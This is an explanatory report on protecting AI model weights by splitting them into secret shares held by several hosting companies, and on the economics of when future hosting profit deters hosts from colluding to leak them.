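# When future hosting income keeps hosts from leaking secret-shared AI model weights

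## How shared custody of model weights works, and why it depends on the hosts

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In shared custody, the company that trained the model (the developer) splits the weights into pieces called shares and gives one share to each of several hosting companies (the hosts). The hosts then run the model together, though none of them has a readable copy. The underlying technique is called secret sharing, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published its best-known version in 1979. It protects the weights only as long as too few hosts combine their shares to reconstruct them. Whether hosts do so depends largely on what they stand to gain and what they stand to lose, such as years of expected income from the developer.

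### Why a developer has to trust its hosts

In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as very large matrices of numbers, kept mostly in buildings full of specialised chips. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of these numbers. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chips turn the user's text into numbers and multiply them by one matrix after another. The machine doing the multiplying normally needs the weights in readable form.

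Few organisations have such machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason most people use large language models as a cloud service instead of running them themselves. Many developers also rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which gives those companies physical control over the developers' most valuable asset, the model weights. As Thiergart pointed out, a thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safety training. The developer would also have no say in who used the copy.

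Frontier developers, those with the most capable models, accept this risk and try to contain it. Their hosts run the whole set of weights, but contracts restrict what the hosts may do with them, access controls limit which employees can reach the machines, and in some cases the hardware adds a further barrier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, explains how that barrier works. The developer encrypts the weights before they reach the host. A sealed area of the processor, which even the machine's operating system cannot read, sends out a signed proof of exactly which program it is running. A key server checks the proof and releases the decryption key, so that readable weights exist only inside the sealed area. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer hardware of this kind, and Amazon promises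 in its service terms that its staff cannot get into such machines. The design still depends on the host to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's signing keys. The paper describes only a design and is not evidence of how any particular frontier model runs today.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between the second and third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At roughly the third level, a developer can withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. People who follow AI security disagree about whether senior staff at a cloud company could take the weights. Some think that whoever controls the building can defeat the protections normally used. Others reply that cloud companies already guard against insiders, in some cases to the standard of classified government work, and that the critics have not shown where those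 controls fail.

Under ordinary hosting, one disloyal host is enough to leak the weights. A developer that runs its model at three cloud companies has given each a complete copy, so each new host is another way to lose them. Secret sharing raises the number of disloyal hosts needed for a leak. However, no public record shows a frontier developer serving a model from secret shares, so this report has to use the contracts and prices of ordinary cloud hosting as a proxy for the terms that share-holding hosts would get.

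### Splitting a number

For example, a single weight might be 37 after being scaled up and rounded to a whole number. All arithmetic in this example wraps around at 101, as hours wrap around at 12, so 100 + 3 = 2.

In additive sharing among three hosts, the developer draws two numbers at random, say 64 and 90, and picks the third so that all three add up to the weight, 37. Since 64 + 90 is 154, which wraps to 53, the third number has to be 85. Each host gets one number. The first two hosts can work out that theirs add up to 53, but the third number could be anything from 0 to 100, so the weight could be too. Recovering it takes all three numbers. This protects the weight against leaks, but the model stops as soon as one host goes offline.

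Shamir's scheme lets the developer require fewer than all the hosts to recover the secret. It works because two points are needed to fix a straight line. The developer draws a line whose height at zero is the secret, 37, and whose slope is random, say 25. Hosts 1, 2 and 3 get the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 62, 87 and 112, except that numbers wrap around at 101, so 112 becomes 11. Hosts 1 and 2 can together work out that the line rises by 25 per step, so its height at zero is 62 minus 25, or 37. Host 1 alone can't work out the secret, because a line through its point exists for every possible secret, with a slope of 62 if the secret is 0, 61 if the secret is 1, and so on.

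That is a 2-of-3 scheme. In the general k-of-n scheme, any k of the n shares rebuild the secret, and k is called the threshold. For a higher threshold, the developer replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree t, and any t + 1 shares recover it, so k is t + 1. A host with fewer than k shares of a weight learns nothing about the weight, even with unlimited computing power.

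The developer repeats the procedure for every weight with fresh random numbers, so each share is at least about as large as the model itself. Researchers have built similar small systems. *FuSeFL* (2025), a design for training a model jointly on several parties' private data, keeps the model split between two servers so that neither server can read it.

### Computing on shares, and what it costs

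Rebuilding the weights for every user question would defeat the purpose of splitting them, so the hosts use multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating with shares. Each host ends up with a share of the answer, and only the user combines the shares. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) explains that addition needs no contact between the hosts. Each host adds its share of one number to its share of the other, and the results are shares of the sum.

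Multiplication does need contact. In a common method the hosts prepare in advance by obtaining shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. To multiply a weight w by an input x, they jointly reveal the differences w − a and x − b. The random numbers mask w and x, so the differences give nothing away. The hosts then use the identity

wx = ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b).

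Every term on the right is public, secret-shared, or a public number times a secret-shared value, so each host can compute its share of the result alone. Each prepared set of random numbers can be used for only one multiplication.

Shamir shares also allow a more direct method, in which each host multiplies its own two shares. The products lie on a curve of twice the degree, so recovering the result takes 2k − 1 hosts. A developer using this method with five hosts can set k no higher than three, so the method of computing can limit how large a conspiracy the scheme withstands.

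Language models do this billions of times per token, and they also contain steps that are neither addition nor multiplication, which need even more messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of this general type. The largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024, while ordinary public models have passed a trillion. With secret sharing among three parties, a model of 7 billion weights took 164 seconds per token, so a reply of 100 tokens, about 75 words, would take more than four and a half hours. Das and colleagues project about 27 minutes per token for 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours for 405 billion. They extrapolated these figures from a much smaller model, though changing the assumed growth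 rate did not change the order of magnitude. An unprotected model of 70 billion weights needs tens of milliseconds per token.

Faster designs move the work into the preparation stage. One uses two parties and a dealer, a third party that hands out the random material. Das and colleagues project that this design would take 115 seconds per token with 70 billion weights, but the dealer would first have to deliver about 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys, which takes some 20 minutes on the network they assume. The developer could act as dealer, since it already knows the weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on this family of designs. It took 10.6 seconds to run Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, once over a text of 64 tokens, against 12.5 seconds for the earlier system, and it also needed 160 gigabytes of keys. By default it hides the user's text but treats the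 weights as public, so these figures are optimistic estimates of the time and data needed to hide both.

Many of the fastest results also assume that the machines are close together. The 164-second figure comes from a fast local network. Huang and colleagues doubt that this setup is realistic, because servers that share a site and perhaps an owner are hard to guarantee against collusion. They treat long-distance links as the normal case, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 milliseconds on a local network. Computation will therefore probably be slower when the hosts are truly independent.

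Dividing a model's layers among servers is faster than secret-sharing its weights, but it gives up most of the secrecy. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) describes a system that does this while keeping the first and last layers with the model's owner. Llama 3.1 8B, with its middle layers on two sets of servers, produced about one token per second, compared with roughly 40 on a single machine. Every server could read the layers it ran, whereas the holder of a secret share has only random-looking numbers.

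### What happens when k hosts cooperate

All of this protection assumes that fewer than k hosts work together against the developer, an assumption cryptographers call non-collusion. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 also assume that every party follows the agreed procedure and only tries to learn from the data it handles. Four protect against parties that cheat as well. That protection is useful, but it does not help once the cheating parties hold k shares.

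Any k hosts can rebuild the weights without breaking any cryptography if they agree to pool their shares. The shares must belong to the same set, because a share refresh replaces every share with a new one, and old shares can't be combined with new ones. The developer may not notice, since the hosts can combine their shares on machines other than the ones that serve the model. Here, a leak means that at least k hosts pool their shares and then sell, publish or privately use the rebuilt weights.

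Mathematics alone cannot stop k hosts from combining their shares, so something else must, and the usual candidate is the hosts' commercial interest. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that a cloud company follows the rules because its business relies on customers' trust, which any discovered tampering would destroy. Their concern is a single cloud company that might read users' prompts, and they do not examine how much future business it takes to keep a company honest, or what happens if tampering is unlikely to be discovered. Both questions matter a good deal for hosts that could sell a frontier model.

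### Terms from game theory

Economists study this kind of trade-off as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what happened before. Hosting fits this description fairly well, since each year every host either keeps its share to itself or joins a leak, and the developer either renews the contract or switches to other hosts. If the parties met only once, a host would have no future income from the developer to weigh against the gain from a leak.

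How much a host values future income depends on its discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar received a year from now is worth to it today. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. A host with a low δ gives little weight to income it might lose in five years.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party would do better by changing only its own plan. If leaking the weights takes k hosts and k is two or more, no single host can leak them, so every host staying honest can be an equilibrium even when k hosts would profit from leaking together. A useful condition for honesty therefore has to hold against groups of hosts as well as single hosts.

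The developer's main deterrent in such a game is the threat never again to pay a host that it catches leaking, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat works if the future profit at stake is larger than the host's gain from one leak, and if the host believes the developer would follow through. The host is likely to believe this when the developer can easily rent elsewhere and so loses little by dropping it. If only a handful of companies own enough chips, a host may reasonably suspect that the developer would have to come back.

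Backward induction means working out what the parties will do in the last period and reasoning from there to the first. If everyone knows which year the hosts' dealings with the developer will end, then in that year the hosts have no later income from the developer to lose, and they will leak the weights if they can profit from it at all. A developer that foresees this will not hire them for that year. The year before then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier year, so the developer should never hand out the shares. The argument fails if neither side can tell which year will be the last, because it starts from a known final year.

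## The basic condition: one leak against future hosting profit

Suppose that a developer notices every leak at once, knows which hosts took part and never pays them again. A host then has no financial reason to leak if the future income it would lose is worth at least as much to it as its share of the leak's value. This basic case leaves out that real developers may miss a leak or blame the wrong company, and that real hosts also risk lawsuits and prosecution.

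Let π be the host's yearly hosting profit, meaning what it earns from the developer above what the same capacity would earn in its next best use. Let g be one host's payoff from a leak, and G the payoff to the whole group of colluders. The continuation value, V, is what all the host's future hosting profit is worth today. If the host has just received a yearly payment, the next one is a year away and worth δπ today, the one after that is worth δ²π, and so on:

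V = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + ...

With a fixed number of payments left, the sum stops after that many terms. If the relationship has no planned end, there is a shortcut. A year from now the host will have collected π and will be looking at the same endless series of payments, which will again be worth V. So V = δ(π + V), and solving for V gives

V = δπ/(1 − δ).

The host stays honest if

g ≤ V.

### A running example

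In an illustrative example, three hosts hold shares of a developer's weights, and any two of them can rebuild the weights. Each host earns $1 billion a year in profit from hosting and has a discount factor of 0.9. A leak pays $6 billion in total, or $3 billion to each of two colluders.

| Payments still to come | V for each host | Is V at least the $3 billion from a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| No planned end | $9.00 billion | Yes |
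| Five | $3.69 billion | Yes |
| Four | $3.10 billion | Yes, barely |
| Three | $2.44 billion | No |

If the hosting relationship has no planned end, staying honest is worth three times as much to the host as leaking. The two would be worth the same if the host's discount factor fell to 0.75, because V would then be $3 billion. In general, the lowest discount factor that keeps a host honest in an open-ended relationship is g/(g + π).

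The table assumes the host decides just after a payment, when leaking is most tempting. A day before the payment, honesty would be worth about $10 billion, since another $1 billion is about to arrive. Monthly payments help a little, raising V just after a payment from $9 billion to about $9.45 billion at the same yearly profit and discounting.

### A leak happens only once

Economists usually introduce this reasoning with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The textbook chapter *16.6 Supergames* uses two firms that can each cut prices at the other's expense. If each firm responds to a price cut by permanently cutting its own price, neither gains by cutting first as long as δ is at least ½.

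Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied threats of this type in general. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe his strategies as particularly simple. After any deviation, the players permanently return to the one-off equilibrium, which is what they would do if they met only once. If the players are patient enough, this threat supports any outcome they all prefer to that equilibrium. The threat is credible because nobody gains by departing from the one-off equilibrium while the others stick to it. The developer's threat never to rehire a host that leaks fits this pattern. If the developer dealt only once with a host it expected to leak, it would not hand over the shares, and refusing to rehire the host repeats that choice in every later dealing.

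Hosts face a different choice from players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who choose again every round and can return to cooperating after cheating. A host can't take back a leak, and it will earn little from leaking the same weights twice. RAND (2024) reports one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and possibly a second. So a host only has to choose when to leak, if ever, rather than set a policy for each round.

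With π, δ and g constant and no planned end, the best date is easy to find. A host that leaks after t more payments does as well as an honest host until then. At that point it takes g and gives up a future worth V. Its plan is therefore worth

V − δᵗ(V − g)

today. In the example, leaking now is worth $3 billion, leaking after one more payment is worth $3.6 billion, and leaking after two is worth $4.14 billion. The value keeps climbing towards $9 billion without ever reaching it, so the host never leaks. If g were larger than V, every year of waiting would lower the value and the host would leak at once. No date in between is ever best.

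This changes when the contract has a known end. With five payments left, staying honest throughout is worth $3.69 billion and leaking now is worth $3 billion. But collecting all five payments and then leaking is worth $5.46 billion if the weights still sell for the same price, so a host that passes the test today may still leak later. A host that fails the test may also wait. With three payments left, leaking now is worth $3 billion and never leaking is worth $2.44 billion, but collecting the three payments and then leaking is worth $4.63 billion. For a contract with a fixed end, g ≤ V means only that leaking now is no better than never leaking. How long a host would wait depends on how fast the weights lose value.

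The punishment need not last forever. Fudenberg and Maskin also describe strategies that punish a cheat only until the gain is wiped out, then return to cooperation. In the example, losing four yearly payments costs a host $3.10 billion, slightly more than it gets from the leak, so a four-year ban would be only just enough. A developer with few other hosts to choose from might find such a ban easier to stick to than a permanent one, but the returning host would get shares of a newer model to leak. A ban also doesn't make up for the developer's loss, which may be far larger than the hosts' gain.

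### Why profit counts and revenue does not

Suppose each host in the example receives $8 billion a year from the developer. If the developer drops one of them, that host still has its buildings and chips, which it might rent to other customers for $7 billion a year at the same running cost. The leak would then cost it only $1 billion a year, so V would be $9 billion. Someone who counted the full $8 billion in revenue would put V at $72 billion and wrongly conclude that hardly any leak could tempt the host.

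The distinction matters because the revenue figures are so large. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. We can infer little about π from that figure without estimating what Microsoft could have earned from other customers with the same machines.

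At the moment, a host that loses a developer could probably earn a good deal from other tenants. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Anthropic used about $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. When developers will pay extra for capacity at short notice, the host should find a new tenant quickly. It could even earn more than before, if its old contract fixed a price below the current short-term rate. In that case π is negative while the shortage lasts, and the developer's threat to leave does not deter the host from leaking. A glut of chips would have the opposite effect.

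Some of the host's costs work in the developer's favour. If a host has built a facility that only this developer can use, the income from it ends with the contract, so all of that income counts towards π, even if the host is only earning back what it spent. An ordinary data hall has a similar but smaller effect, since it may stand empty for some months before a new tenant moves in.

### What honesty costs the developer

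A host that earns only a competitive return has a π of zero, because its capacity would earn just as much elsewhere. V is then also zero, so any leak payoff is enough to tempt it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, reached the same conclusion about firms that promise good products and could deliver bad ones. In their model, a firm selling at the competitive price always cheats, even though every customer learns of the cheating by the next period and never buys such a product from it again. The firm loses nothing by this, because those customers brought in no more than a competitive return. Buyers foresee the cheating and refuse to pay for quality they won't get.

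Klein and Leffler's solution is to pay the seller more than the competitive price, so that the seller has something to lose. They compare the extra payment to "protection money" and trace the idea back to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because of the precious metals in their care. Smith's example is closer to a host's position than Klein and Leffler's model is, because a leak looks a lot like theft, which they leave out.

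The payoff from leaking weights doesn't depend on the hosting fee, so the developer can raise the fee to strengthen a host's incentive to stay honest without making a leak more profitable. In Klein and Leffler's model, a higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat sells its bad products at the higher price. A large enough premium still works there, provided that the cheat can't expand its sales too much; at an interest rate of 5 percent, the limit is about twenty times its honest sales. The developer's disadvantage is that the payoff from a leak can be far larger relative to the fee. A seller of bad goods gains from one period's sales, whereas two hosts that sell a frontier model might collect many years' worth of hosting profit at once.

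Shapiro worked out the size of the premium in an article on reputation, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), and in its working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). The seller's profit per period has to equal the interest rate for that period times the one-off gain from cheating. For a host in an open-ended relationship this is g ≤ V turned around:

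π ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11.1 percent. With $3 billion at stake, each host must earn at least $333 million a year more from hosting than from its next best option. The hosts in the example earn three times that.

The minimum premium for all three hosts together is $1 billion a year. Serving its customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or $4.8 billion a year at that rate (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The premium would add about a fifth to that cost, before counting the much larger cost of computing on secret shares. Shorter contracts are more expensive. With five payments left, each host would need $814 million a year for V to match the leak payoff, and with three, $1.23 billion. No premium is enough in a year that both sides know is the last.

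The developer may get some of this money back. In Shapiro's model, a new seller starts at a loss because buyers don't yet believe in its quality, and its later profits only repay that loss. Hosts competing for a lucrative contract might likewise accept poor terms in the early years. Klein and Leffler expect rival sellers to spend the premium on things that lose their value if customers leave. Either way, a host can't recover what it spent to win the contract, whether or not it leaks, so it can have a great deal to lose by leaking even if the contract as a whole earns it only a normal return.

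It is harder for the developer to tell whether it is paying a premium at all. Klein and Leffler point out that a high price can reflect either a generous margin or an inefficient seller. A fee well above the market rate may cover the costs of the host's bad management and include hardly any π. The developer can get better evidence from the host's visible spending on assets that are useless to anyone else, or from the host's accounts if it has the right to inspect them.

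Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, found premiums of this kind in ordinary commercial contracts. Franchise owners tend to neglect the effect of their conduct on the parent company's profits. In Klein's account, the contract gives the owner a stream of extra income that makes the agreement worth keeping, instead of trying to spell out good performance. Hosting is fairly similar, since a developer would also find it hard to list and check everything a host must not do with its share. But if the premium costs more than the developer gains from shared custody, the developer would do better to build its own data centres or accept the risks of ordinary hosting.

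### How much a leak could pay

All of this depends on g, the least certain number in the example. No public sale of stolen frontier weights has set a price. The hosts would earn nothing directly by publishing the weights, but they could sell them to another AI company or use the weights themselves. A government might also want them for reasons that have little to do with profit.

A rival developer could train a similar model instead of buying the leaked weights, so what it would save on training puts a rough ceiling on the price. That ceiling could be surprisingly low if it counts only a single training run. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses data up to July 2026 to put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But developing a model takes much more than one run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion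 on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs of the models it released, and most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. R&D World puts its research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Kahn describes what is evidently the same sum as spending on computing and infrastructure. If Sacra's figures are right, that description is wrong, because they imply a total computing bill of about $8.9 billion for those six months, including the cost of serving customers. The $9.74 billion probably also covers salaries and other research costs.

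If two hosts could sell the weights for the whole of each sum and split the money equally, the honesty condition would look like this:

| What the buyer saves | G | g for each of two hosts | Yearly profit each host needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, OpenAI 2024 | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $28 million |
| Training, Anthropic 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.05 billion | $228 million |
| Computing for research, OpenAI 2024 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $278 million |
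| Running example | $6 billion | $3 billion | $333 million |
| All research, Anthropic 2026 at the first-half rate | $19.5 billion | $9.74 billion | $1.08 billion |

A hosting profit of $1 billion a year is enough in every row except the last. The $6 billion in that row is probably too high for a sale to a competent rival, though. A year's research budget pays for failed experiments, several models and work on the next generation, while a buyer of leaked weights gets a single finished model. Epoch AI also argues that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, the weights would save such a rival less than the original developer spent. The rival would also pay less because the developer might sue it and the hosts might sell another copy to someone else.

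A buyer might also pay more than the training cost it saves. Training takes time, and a company several months behind may lose more from the delay than it would spend on chips. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, so even a small part of the leader's market is worth billions. Research budgets are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year. A host that finds several buyers can collect payment from each, although each will offer less if it expects the others to have the same model.

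A host that builds its own models could benefit from a leak without finding a buyer for the weights. It could study the leaked model, train its own models to imitate it or sell its output under another name. Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft have sold Anthropic the most future computing, and Epoch AI counts the AI laboratories of Google (part of Alphabet) and xAI (now part of SpaceX) among the best-resourced frontier developers. The margins on selling output are attractive. R&D World cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent, and that one model, Opus 4.8, earned above 85 percent. At 85 percent, each dollar of sales costs 15 cents to produce, so a host with the same costs could halve the price and still earn a 70 percent gross margin.

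To gain $3 billion at a margin of 70 percent, the host would have to sell about $4.3 billion of output from a model it could not admit to having. It would also have to sell quickly, because what customers will pay for a stolen model should fall fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. Only part of the margin is a gain from the leak, because the chips running the stolen model could have earned rent from someone else. g should exclude that rent for the same reason that π excludes what a host could earn elsewhere.

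Computing power limits who can use the weights, but probably not by much. RAND lists only two things that someone with a model's weights still needs to run it, computing power and the model's architecture. It estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. A hosting company already has chips, and so do many potential buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

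Colluding hosts need almost no computing to rebuild the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of protection by dividing the computing an attacker needs to obtain an equally good model by the computing used to train the original. In the paper's system, each participant holds a different part of the model, and the parts keep changing so that pieces from different times don't fit together. In tests on models of about a billion weights or fewer, an attacker who tried to repair such a mismatch by further training needed at least 60 percent of the data required to train from scratch. For two hosts in the example who hold shares from the same set, the ratio is close to zero.

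The cost of training a model is a poor guide to what a government would pay for its weights. A government that wants the model for military or intelligence work doesn't need to earn its money back, and if its companies can't get the chips to train a comparable model, it can't judge the price against the cost of training one. RAND urges AI companies to plan for high-priority operations by nation-states, a threat that companies often leave out of their security planning. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists cyber threats connected with China and export controls among its risks.

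In the running example, a government would have to pay each of two hosts more than $9 billion to outweigh the value of an open-ended relationship. The total, a little over $18 billion, is less than Anthropic will spend on research in 2026 even if its spending stays at the first-half rate, and several governments could afford it. To be safe against a $50 billion offer, a developer would have to leave each of its three hosts a profit of about $2.8 billion a year, or $8.3 billion in all. The largest developers might still be able to afford that. But a government can also threaten a host, order it to hand over its share if the host is within its jurisdiction, or recruit an engineer with access to the share and no stake in the company's future profit. No commercial V protects against these methods, because the person who decides whether to leak isn't weighing the host's hosting profit.

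## From one host to a group: how the threshold changes the condition

No host in the running example can leak the weights alone, so the test g ≤ V depends on how two colluders would divide the $6 billion. Suppose host A would lose $4 billion in future hosting profit by leaking, and host B would lose $1 billion. A would refuse an equal split, which would give it only $3 billion. But if B took $1.5 billion and A took $4.5 billion, both would gain more than they lost. Such a split is possible because the $6 billion exceeds their combined loss of $5 billion.

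Any group can do this if G is larger than the total its members would lose. If G is smaller, every division leaves at least one member with less than it gave up, and that member does better by staying honest. Number the hosts from the one with the least to lose to the one with the most. If hosts can pay each other, the developer's threat to stop paying them works when

V₁ + V₂ + ... + Vₖ ≥ G.

The sum covers only k hosts because a larger group normally has the same weights to sell but more income to lose. Security therefore depends on the k hosts with the least to lose, and the other hosts' income does not increase it.

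This condition treats the colluders as one company. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, found that this is correct when the members of a group can pay each other secretly. In one of their examples, a firm regularly buys $10 worth of goods from two suppliers, either of which could fill the whole order. In a single dealing, the firm could play the suppliers off against each other and keep the full $10. With repeated dealings and a discount factor of two-thirds, the suppliers can keep $3 each, provided everyone sees who pays whom. If the firm and one supplier cut out the other and the firm keeps $4 or more, the suppliers earn nothing from then on, so the supplier that joined the deal regrets it. If the firm keeps less than $4, everyone carries on as before and the firm has lost money. When payments are secret, nobody outside the deal can tell which of the two to punish, so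 the firm gets the full $10 again.

Similarly, a developer that could see how two hosts had divided the proceeds would need to threaten only one of them. With five payments left, two hosts in the running example would give up $7.37 billion for $6 billion, so at least one must receive less than the $3.69 billion it loses. The developer could deter the leak by threatening to drop only that host. If it can't see the payments, it has to be ready to drop both. Two cloud companies that already do business with each other could probably hide a payment between them in the price of something else. Hiding it may cost money, though, so if G is only slightly above their combined loss, the hosts might be unable to divide what remains so that both gain.

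### Equal and unequal hosts

Here is what different groups in the example would lose by leaking, to set against the $6 billion they would gain:

| Payments still to come | Two equal hosts | Three equal hosts | Two small hosts with $0.5 billion a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planned end | $18.00 billion | $27.00 billion | $9.00 billion |
| Five | $7.37 billion | $11.06 billion | $3.69 billion |
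| Four | $6.19 billion | $9.29 billion | $3.10 billion |
| Three | $4.88 billion | $7.32 billion | $2.44 billion |
| Two | $3.42 billion | $5.13 billion | $1.71 billion |

When any two of the three hosts can rebuild the weights, the threat works with four payments left but not with three. If the developer requires all three shares, the threat still works with three payments left but not with two. As with a single host, a group that passes the test may still plan to leak later.

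Suppose the developer pays out the same $3 billion of profit a year, but one host earns $2 billion of it and the other two earn $0.5 billion each. The average income per host is unchanged. With five payments left, the two small hosts would together lose only $3.69 billion by leaking, which is less than they would gain. They would need eleven remaining payments to have no incentive to leak. The large host's income gives no protection because the small hosts don't need its share. If the developer required all three shares, the uneven split would do no harm, because any leak would need the large host's share.

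*TEE-BFT* (2025), a model of collusion among data-centre providers, allows for such differences by giving each provider its own potential loss from legal penalties, damage to its reputation and damage to its balance sheet. A developer choosing hosts should look hardest at those with the smallest losses, and these may not be the smallest companies. A huge cloud company that earns next to nothing on this particular contract has a low V, however much it earns elsewhere. (It may also fear for its reputation with other customers, which V leaves out.)

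Price-fixing has a related weakness in that the smallest firm is the most likely to undercut the others. In the simplest case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, a firm with market share s keeps its price high only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. A firm with a quarter of the market therefore needs a discount factor of 0.75. With shared weights, one small host cannot leak the model alone, and the danger comes from having k of them.

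### Adding hosts

A developer may want more hosts so that the service survives when one goes offline. If it leaves k at two and divides the same $3 billion a year among more hosts, each of them has less to lose:

| Hosts | Yearly profit per host | Loss to two hosts, no planned end | Loss to two hosts, five payments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 billion | $18.0 billion | $7.37 billion |
| 4 | $750 million | $13.5 billion | $5.53 billion |
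| 5 | $600 million | $10.8 billion | $4.42 billion |
| 9 | $333 million | $6.0 billion | $2.46 billion |
| 10 | $300 million | $5.4 billion | $2.21 billion |

Adding a fourth host breaks deterrence when five payments are left, and adding a tenth breaks it even in an open-ended relationship. The lowest discount factor that keeps two hosts honest in an open-ended relationship rises from 0.75 with three hosts to 0.83 with five and 0.9 with nine. Ivaldi and colleagues found the same tendency among price-fixing firms, where the critical discount factor for n equal firms is 1 − 1/n. It rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three, so firms with a discount factor of 0.6 could keep prices high if there were two of them, but not three.

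The developer could avoid this by paying every new host the full $1 billion, which would raise the total cost accordingly. Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about large numbers. They argue in *More is Merrier* that a big pool of spare servers can help deter collusion, but they combine the pool with rewards and penalties, and they study private database lookups, where a single server gains little by cheating.

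For equal hosts, the condition reduces to

(k/n) × (total continuation value of all n hosts) ≥ G.

For a given total profit, only the ratio of k to n matters, so a 4-of-6 scheme deters a leak exactly as well as a 2-of-3 scheme. In the open-ended example, the smallest total profit that deters a leak is $667 million a year for a 3-of-3 scheme, $1 billion for 2-of-3 and $1.67 billion for 2-of-5.

This is a reason to set k close to n, but a high k also makes the service easier to stop. Any n − k + 1 hosts can do so by going offline, and with 3-of-3 each host can do it alone. Multiplying Shamir shares directly also limits k to at most a simple majority when the number of hosts is odd, and *TEE-BFT* uses the same threshold. With a simple majority, the colluders' fraction of the total profit falls from two-thirds with three hosts towards one-half as the number of hosts grows, a much smaller decline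 than with k fixed at two. With five payments left in the example, the threat still works with eleven hosts.

### A leak that keeps paying

So far G has been a single sum. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition for a group that can earn money repeatedly from one leak.

Their main case comes from blockchains such as Ethereum. A trader who sees someone else's large purchase waiting in the queue can buy just before it and sell just after it at the higher price. To prevent this, users can encrypt their transactions with a key whose shares a committee holds. The committee decrypts each batch only after fixing the order of the transactions. Any k members can still decrypt early, though, and sell the transactions' contents or the ability to decrypt them. If the committee keeps the same key for a long time, one sale also exposes all the later batches.

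Lin and colleagues divide time into rounds, each with its own hidden data. Let vₜ be what a group can earn from early access to the data of round t. The reach of a leak is the set of rounds whose data the buyer can then read, which may be one round or all later ones. Let κ be the group's total loss from leaking, including any stake it forfeits, legal penalties and lost future rewards. For hosts that lose only their hosting income, κ is the sum of their continuation values. A leak in round t is worth

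Λₜ = vₜ + δvₜ₊₁ + δ²vₜ₊₂ + ...

where the sum includes only the rounds within the leak's reach. The penalty deters the group if and only if κ ≥ Λₜ for every t. Honest custody is safe if this holds for every group of at least k members.

The proof assumes that a leak is public and ends the group's role in the system. A group can therefore leak only once and, like a single host, chooses only when to do it. Leaking in round t gains it Λₜ − κ, and discounting can't turn a loss into a gain. So if leaking is unprofitable in every round, no plan is more profitable than honesty, and if it is profitable in some round, the group can profit by staying honest until then and leaking. For hosts with a fixed number of payments left, κ shrinks as the contract nears its end. Lin and colleagues also prove a version for penalties that change over time, in which the group's loss must be at least the leak's value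 in every round.

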